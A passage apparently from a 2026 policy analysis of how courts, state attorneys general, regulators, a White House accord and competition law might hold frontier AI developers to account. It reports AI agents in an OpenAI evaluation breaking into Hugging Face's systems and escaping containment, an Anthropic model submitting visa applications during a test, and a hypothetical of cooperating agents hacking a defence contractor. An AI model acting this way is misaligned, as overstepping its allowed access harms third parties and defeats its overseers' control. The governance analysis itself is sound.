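Courts can act only when somebody brings a case, though, and the patient would face several obstacles. She needs standing, which roughly means that the wrong injured her personally. She also has to name a legal duty that the developer broke. She would probably claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and the developer would answer that the thief committed the crime. She needs evidence that this model helped and that reasonable safeguards would have stopped it, but the developer holds most of the records. Finally, the court needs a useful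 remedy. Money might cover the cost of identity theft, but no order can make her records private again.

Even a rich claimant can fail for lack of evidence. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit in which Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. According to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets.

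### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's other case against OpenAI, filed in August 2024, was the most ambitious attempt so far to have a court overrule a frontier developer. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI when it was purely a charity. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he claimed that Altman and Brockman had since turned it into an $800 billion business that abandoned its mission.

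Two claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets for something other than their purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that rightly belongs to someone else). Musk also accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports. OpenAI replied that Musk had demanded control, left when the others refused, and sued only after founding a competitor.

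The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete until 2023, or at least that he didn't know of it until then. That year, Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because the two sides disputed the facts.

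On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that both claims were filed too late. When they returned their verdict, an expert witness had just begun explaining to Judge Gonzalez Rogers how $134 billion of OpenAI's value derived from Musk's gifts. The verdict was advisory, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact that are supported by good evidence, and she had said the finding in this case was (The Decoder, 2026).

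The verdict left open the main question about OpenAI's charitable purpose, because the jury didn't decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI's leaders had breached it. The jury also didn't consider Microsoft's role or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The case shows that donors must sue promptly, but it offers little other guidance to anyone who wants to turn an AI charity into a business.

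It is hard to sue promptly when a company changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 might have been told that the non-profit was still in charge and had lost nothing yet.

The trial did make a lot of information public, including Sutskever's account of Altman's dismissal and testimony from Toner and McCauley. Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private journal, in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI would hardly have published any of this voluntarily, but most of it emerged more than two years after the events.

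### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose?

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group to weigh the interests of people the company materially affects, along with profit and the company's stated purpose. But it gives those people no right to sue if the directors fail to do so.

Only shareholders who together own 2 per cent of the company can bring that complaint. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which a small charity with a rich donor could afford. OpenAI isn't listed, and at the $852 billion valuation reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026), 2 per cent would cost about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation own enough, but hardly anyone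 who might object to their decisions does. Going public may therefore make a company's stated purpose easier to enforce, although people usually worry that it will do the opposite.

Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. A director's balancing decision meets the legal standard if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the safety tests carefully and released the model anyway would nearly always meet that standard. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who get the balance wrong have not acted in bad faith, so the company can usually protect them from damages.

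Shareholders may also struggle to find out what the board did. Delaware requires public benefit corporations only to give shareholders a statement every two years, although the Fletcher School describes them as having to report every year to shareholders and the public. OpenAI has to publish annual reports because California's attorney general insisted on it.

### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

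The two attorneys general could demand this because OpenAI began as a charity. In Delaware the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California used this position to keep the non-profit in control, and OpenAI has acknowledged making several changes after talks with their offices.

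No judge ruled on OpenAI's restructuring plan. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed to restructure and a lawsuit from either of them could have delayed it for years. Parliament used similar leverage over the East India Company each time the company's charter was about to expire.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) preserves some of this leverage. OpenAI's non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office can hire experts at the non-profit's expense to review major transactions and can take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement ends only if both sides consent. In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried, who studies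 the "Ben & Jerry's risk", said he expects that OpenAI might ask for easier terms if the structure hurts its share sale. Attorneys general are elected, so the answer could depend on who holds the office then.

One critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is some evidence against this. He said his safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that called the restructuring a major loss for the public, reports this testimony in an audit of the agreements. The audit also found no public evidence that the non-profit has any staff to oversee the company. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI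 still hadn't named a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board.

The Hugging Face incident has put the agreements to a harder test. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI about it. Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By early September Bonta had opened an investigation too, according to a POLITICO report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

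The agreement's most important rule is that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. To enforce it, Bonta would probably have to prove what the directors were thinking. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. These decisions look careless now, but that doesn't prove anybody put profit ahead of safety, and there is no sign that the directors knew about them.

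Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over its mission. States can still sue either company under their consumer protection, privacy or competition laws.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Families have had more success than Musk in getting courts to consider what AI companies did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product, whose maker can be liable for a defective design, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court has reviewed that reasoning in her case.

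The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Gioino reports that the company now faces multiple wrongful-death suits over claims that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. OpenAI denied that it caused Adam's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Causation is the hardest thing to prove in such cases, because a person in distress usually has other troubles. But these families have an advantage over the hospital patient, because a transcript records what the chatbot said.

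Both companies changed their products before any jury reached a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raine suit was filed, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Politicians and journalists were also pressing the companies, but much of their evidence came from the lawsuits.

States have followed the families in taking legal action. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and named Altman personally. The state accuses the company of putting profit before safety and cites chat logs connected with a 2025 attack at Florida State University, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Under Scrutiny Amid Legal Challenges*. Florida had already opened a criminal investigation in April. Later in June it emerged that 42 attorneys general were jointly investigating OpenAI, and The Next Web reports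 that New York had demanded the company's records on minors, advertising and user data. Naming Altman may matter more than the size of any claim, because a company can treat damages as a business expense, but an executive can't easily treat a criminal charge that way.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little may be left for claimants to collect. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Claimants normally have to share such proceeds with the company's other creditors.

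The bankruptcy also put users' private conversations up for sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. When Character.AI announced the auction result, it said that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The buyer will therefore hold adults' private chats, while Character.AI, which made the original privacy promises, may have no money left to pay for breaking them.

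### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The largest known payment by a frontier developer in a lawsuit came from a copyright case, not a safety case. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a library was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept the models.

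The payment equalled more than three months of Anthropic's revenue at the time, which was running at about $5 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in the same amount in a little over eight days. A company growing this quickly can treat a very large settlement as a small debt to be paid later from much higher income.

Deterrence depends less on how a penalty compares with a company's revenue than on how it compares with what the company gains by breaking the law. If Anthropic had bought all those books at $30 each, it would have spent about $15 million, so piracy cost it roughly 100 times as much. The settlement probably deters piracy, which is cheap to avoid, while barely affecting larger decisions such as how fast to build the next model.

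Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle because American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately infringed. For the books in the settlement, the maximum would have been about $72 billion. The authors didn't have to prove how much each had lost, whereas victims of an AI accident generally have to prove their losses.

Other developers still don't know exactly what copyright law requires of them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that three years after the Authors Guild sued OpenAI, a federal judge in Manhattan has yet to decide whether the company's training was fair use. The judge accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November alone.

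### Can liability prevent a catastrophe?

The argument for liability is that a developer that pays for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The government doesn't have to know which precautions those are, because the developer usually knows best and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

A company can't pay in full for harm that exceeds what it is worth, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no working courts. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident reveals that a company had risked a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

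Suppose a careless way of testing models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 million break-in and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $100 million, but a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for only 15 per cent of the damage, so other people bear $85 million of the expected cost. To shift that $85 million back to the company, a court would add extra damages when a break-in happens. Because the chance of a break-in is only 1 per cent, the extra damages would have to be $8.5 billion.

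The Hugging Face incident looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind, but a court would struggle to apply the formula to it. The award depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, and these would be 85 times the loss. Companies facing such bills would also have a strong reason to hide their accidents. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. That might work better, because an insurer has to estimate the risk in advance and can refuse to cover a reckless company.

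A court must also work out whose AI did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. Agents from several companies cooperate on the job and break into a defence contractor's network, and some of them no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through a new kind of corporation, with identifiable human owners and its own assets that a court could seize. They think the threat of losing those assets would deter the agents themselves. This depends on agents caring about resources they can hold only through the corporation, so an agent able to steal computing power elsewhere would be harder to deter. The simpler half of the proposal, a record connecting every agent to a responsible person, would help victims even if the rest failed.

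### Getting to court in time

Many users have agreed not to go to court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers require arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days. Arbitrators can award money, but they normally hear one person's claim at a time, their proceedings are mostly private, and their decisions don't bind later judges. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into arbitration because of terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. The hospital patient would be in a better position because she never accepted any terms.

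Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop something. But the claimant has to show quickly that the danger is real and that money couldn't repair the harm later. Musk asked for an injunction to halt OpenAI's restructuring, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. Someone who feared an unreleased model would have even less evidence unless an employee had told them about it.

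Of the four conditions, courts best meet independence, because a developer can't dismiss a judge or cut the court's budget. They also have a powerful lever, though most claimants can use it only after the damage is done. Courts get excellent information once a case is under way, but almost none before. Motive depends on the claimant. Grieving parents have an overwhelming reason to sue, but a settlement that is right for them can leave the public without a ruling. Musk, who refused to settle, had a competing company. Hugging Face, the victim with perhaps the clearest claim against OpenAI in 2026, announced that it was working with OpenAI on the response.

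Legislators could make such claims easier to bring by borrowing from copyright law. They could set a fixed sum for every computer system that a developer's agents enter without permission, so that victims wouldn't have to prove their losses. A developer would then know before it ran the test how much poor containment could cost it per system, and would owe the money even if the agents did little damage.

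## Can regulators bind companies that know more than they do?

A court usually has to wait until someone is hurt and willing to sue, but a regulator can inspect a company before any harm occurs. To do that well, the regulator has to understand what it is inspecting. Frontier developers hold the models and most of the evidence about them, and they employ many of the people who can interpret that evidence.

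When a company knows more than its regulator, economists call the gap an information asymmetry. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains why the gap is unusually large in AI. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use public science to predict how it will behave. Nobody outside a developer can do this with its best closed models. Trade secret law protects the methods behind those models, whereas many earlier technologies relied on patents, which require inventors to publish how an invention works. Even the developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do.

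A regulator that depends on companies for its facts is also more prone to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, because an industry cares intensely about its own rules while most voters barely notice them. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may hear the industry's view every day, lack the means to check it, and hope to work in the industry later.

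### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all of this work itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. Two of Boeing's technical pilots hid this change from the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed, and the pilots' manuals left MCAS out. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, which looks more like regulatory capture than ignorance.

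The FAA had the power to ground the MAX, and it did so for 20 months after the second crash. It could have used that power before the first crash if the right officials had known what the software did.

AI regulators have to recruit from a small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting California's AI law into practice, lists 13 writers and five advisers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under that law. None of these moves is improper, and the state badly needs such people. But an official who may apply for a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

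### The rules in December 2026

Lawmakers mostly identify frontier models by how many calculations a developer used to train them. The table compares the main European and American rules.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No general law on frontier models |
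| Who is covered | Developers selling in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 | Developers that volunteer |
| What they must disclose | Technical documents, a summary of training data and, for the largest models, risk assessments and serious incidents | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | Nothing, though they may offer early access to models |
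| Who inspects | The European Commission's AI Office | Nobody routinely | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National security agencies, by invitation |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| Enforcement | Fines possible only since August 2026 | The state attorney general can sue | Not yet possible | None |

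The federal column is based on a June 2026 executive order. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that developers can let security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models early, but the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

The White House has also asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means replacing them with a federal rule. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the plan includes no new regulatory body, and Congress had not enacted it by 1 July. A president acting alone can order lawsuits against the states but can't cancel their laws.

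Ziosi describes the thinking behind SB 53 as "trust but verify". Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. California therefore lets each developer design its own safety practices, requires it to publish them, and hopes to learn enough to write better laws later. A large developer violates the act if it doesn't follow its published framework.

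So far, regulators trust companies more than they verify what companies tell them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Because OpenAI wrote the rule, it was in a good position to explain what it had meant. It can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

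SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems injured nobody, so that rule did not cover them. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents escaped during a security evaluation, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this second rule applies.

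Definitions of what companies must report can take years to settle. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that its definition was still unsettled in June 2026.

The AI Office in Brussels has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if a serious risk remains, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the act, but the AI Office has to do more work to check whether it does.

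### How much would a fine hurt?

If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, a fifty-thousandth of Anthropic's annual revenue. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in that much in about eight minutes. A prosecutor could seek fines for several violations, but even a hundred maximum fines would total only 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

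The EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, the same as Anthropic's copyright settlement. A board would notice a fine that size, but a company could still rationally risk it if breaking the rules let it release its next model a month earlier. The AI Office's power to withdraw a model is therefore more likely than the fine to change a developer's behaviour, provided the office is willing to use it.

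Even a small fine can matter, because a finding that Anthropic had lied about a safety test would embarrass it, help people suing it and worry customers such as banks. But someone has to discover the lie first, and the American state laws give officials few means of doing so.

### What the industry's political money bought

Earlier versions of the state laws were tougher. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, has no audit requirement.

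New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to cut the fines by 90 per cent and drop the ban. Hochul also wanted to match California's law, so lobbying may not explain the whole change.

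The companies and their investors have spent far more than these fines could cost them.

- Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI rules, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual.
- Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections in 2026, according to the New York Times.
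- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI regulation.
- On federal lobbying in 2025, Meta spent about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each.

Leading the Future's $125 million is 125 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation, so its donors are presumably more worried about future laws than about that fine.

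The industry's political spending has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. That November, Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Governor Hochul still signed the act a month later. The spending seems to have been more effective at weakening bills than at stopping them, perhaps because many more voters notice when Congress tries to stop their state from making laws at all than follow the size of a fine.

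Anthropic's donation somewhat helps supporters of regulation against the other donors, but it also means AI companies are funding both sides of the argument about how to regulate them. If overseers are in a Red Queen race, where they must keep advancing just to keep up with AI companies, they now need money from one of those companies to do it.

### The White House Accord

With no federal law in place, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI.

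*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop the models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems found.

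The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will continue to let the largest developers regulate themselves.

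The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The published dates include no deadline for auditors to finish any work.

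A White House task force oversees the accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), citing a State Department spokesman, reports that its first case concerned an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders then warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the vice chairs will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems early. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting.

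### Can a voluntary commitment bind?

The accord's main innovation is the outside auditor, but the companies will mostly decide the details that determine whether the auditor can bind them.

An auditor could learn a great deal, but only within the scope the company agrees to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits, and an evaluator might even review controls it had helped design. The accord does leave this gap, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who can perform them.

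If the auditor finds a serious fault, it can only report it to the board committee, and the company decides what to do. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace every member of that committee. The auditor's motive and independence are also doubtful, because the company chooses it, pays it and can decline to rehire it. Arthur Andersen had the same relationship with Enron, although Andersen, unlike this auditor, had a legal duty and could refuse to sign the accounts.

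Frontier AI companies can choose who tests their models, decide which parts the testers can examine, and release a model even if it fails.

A voluntary promise can still gain legal force. Investors could sue Anthropic for securities fraud if it falsely told them that an independent firm had approved its controls, and American consumer law also forbids deceptive claims. Promises sometimes become statutes too. Sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in California. Mascellino notes that the accord's text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. The December audits could be useful practice for that, since legislators could see which kinds of audit found anything.

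### Registering frontier models

Hadfield thinks governments need to see what exists before they can decide how to regulate it. In 2023 Hadfield, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of the most advanced models. Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie guide and has since joined Anthropic.

Before deploying a model, a developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax returns, and could punish false or incomplete answers.

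The most original part of the plan is a duty on buyers. A company that bought access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, just as American employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. A bank that used an unregistered model would face a penalty. Thousands of customers would so help to enforce the rule, and a foreign developer could not avoid it without losing the American market. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could also suspend the affected models' registrations, and customers would have to stop using them.

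This would give regulators better information and a quick way to suspend a model. But they could learn only what the developer knew, and in June 2026 OpenAI didn't understand what its agents were doing. Suspending a model that hospitals rely on could also do so much harm that officials would hesitate, so the power would work best on new models that few people depend on yet. The plan starts with deployment, so models that a company keeps for its own use would need a separate rule.

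Developers will disclose more if competitors can't read their disclosures. But confidentiality also means that if a captured registry received a warning and did nothing, nobody outside would know. An inspector general or a committee of legislators with access to the files would reduce that risk.

### Private certifiers

Dean Ball, the adviser to the Carnegie guide who has since joined OpenAI, doubts that one government agency could keep up with AI. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met its certifier's heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of its models.

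Ball would certify whole companies rather than individual models. Developers adjust their models almost every week, so a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. A company's certificate could also cover its research practices and the models it uses internally, which the registry would probably miss. Competing certifiers could try different methods, and the best methods could spread.

Competition might also reward the most lenient certifier. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, among them government oversight of the certifiers. But the government would need enough expertise to recognise a bad certification,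 and its lack of expertise was a main reason to use private bodies.

The protection from lawsuits also has a drawback. The thief who stole the hospital patient's records was a customer misusing an AI model, so Ball's plan would block the patient's claim against a certified developer. That could be a fair exchange if certification made such thefts much rarer. If it didn't, the patient would have lost the only check on the developer she could use herself.

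### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, which Khan has examined provision by provision. Under the plan, Congress would adopt the common elements of the state laws, including protection for whistleblowers, and add yearly independent audits. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests models. Once CAISI was ready, companies would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before release. Congress would then override state laws about the same risks.

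This goes further than the accord because the evaluation would be compulsory. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. Developers would have to publish its findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that this makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest. Suppose three companies submit models in the same month and CAISI has the staff to evaluate two. The third company could release its model without a completed evaluation, however dangerous the model was. Khan would prefer a missed deadline to trigger a limited extension.

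CAISI would probably be short of staff. Khan reads a draft House bill as implying a budget of about $100 million a year, less than Leading the Future raised in 2025. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but the people who can design them earn far more at the companies.

Khan's other main concern is timing. Congress could abolish the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to work out how to measure dangers such as a model escaping human control. In between, the old rules would be gone and the new ones wouldn't work yet. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had completed a certain number of evaluations.

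Khan also warns of a subtle form of capture. CAISI would develop its tests with the developers and rely partly on their measurements. Whoever designs a test for dangerous self-improvement largely decides what counts as dangerous, so the companies could shape the law's effect without changing its text. CAISI needs their expertise, but it could publish its methods, have others check them and make the final decision itself.

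Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. This is the strongest enforcement power in any of these plans. But the 737 MAX shows that a regulator needs good information to use such a power well.

### An industry-run safety body

By July the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three supported independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the federal government's role. In the September accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

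The best precedent for a body run by the industry comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. Its inspectors are experts, and operators take the grades seriously because a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Operators also knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants.

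AI developers have a similar reason to worry about one another's mistakes. But most nuclear operators in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show a rival's engineers an unreleased model. Competition law may also limit what they can agree on. The nuclear institute has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down, whereas an AI institute would currently have no such regulator to turn to if a company ignored it.

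Khan suggests a simpler arrangement, in which government employees assess every frontier developer directly. The United States has only about five, so the government could do this without waiting for a new profession of auditors to form. Developers could pay for the assessments through a compulsory fee, much as banks and insurers in New York fund the department that supervises them. But developers could not choose the inspector or refuse to renew the contract after a bad report.

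## Would breaking up or separating AI companies bind them?

An inspector who supervises a developer has to keep up with its models year after year. Competition (antitrust) law can sometimes reduce that work by changing what a company may own. For example, a cloud company that owned no AI models couldn't favour its own, so nobody would need to check whether it did.

### Five tools

Suppose a company rents out computing power and also trains its own AI models. A small developer that rents from it suspects that the company's own researchers get the newest chips first. From mildest to strongest, the authorities have these tools:

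- A conduct rule lets the company keep both businesses but forbids it to favour its own models.
- A duty to give access makes it rent chips to every developer on equal terms, much as railways had to carry any customer's freight.
- Merger control can stop a cloud company from buying a model developer in the first place.
- Structural separation forbids every company of this kind to own both a cloud business and AI models.
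- A break-up forces one particular company to sell a business, or divides it into competing firms.

The milder tools require more work from the authorities. To enforce a conduct rule, they would have to notice that the small developer's chips arrived three weeks late and then show that the delay was deliberate. Lina Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, argues that separation suits officials who know less than the companies do, because it removes the reason to cheat and doesn't need constant monitoring. Two years later she became head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law.

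The strongest tools are hard to use under existing American law. It is not illegal for a company to be large or to build something dangerous. A court can normally order a break-up only if the company unlawfully gained or kept a monopoly, or made an unlawful acquisition. Courts rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than half the market, and by one measure even ChatGPT's share of chatbot users has fallen below half. Congress would probably have to pass a law to separate OpenAI's or Anthropic's businesses.

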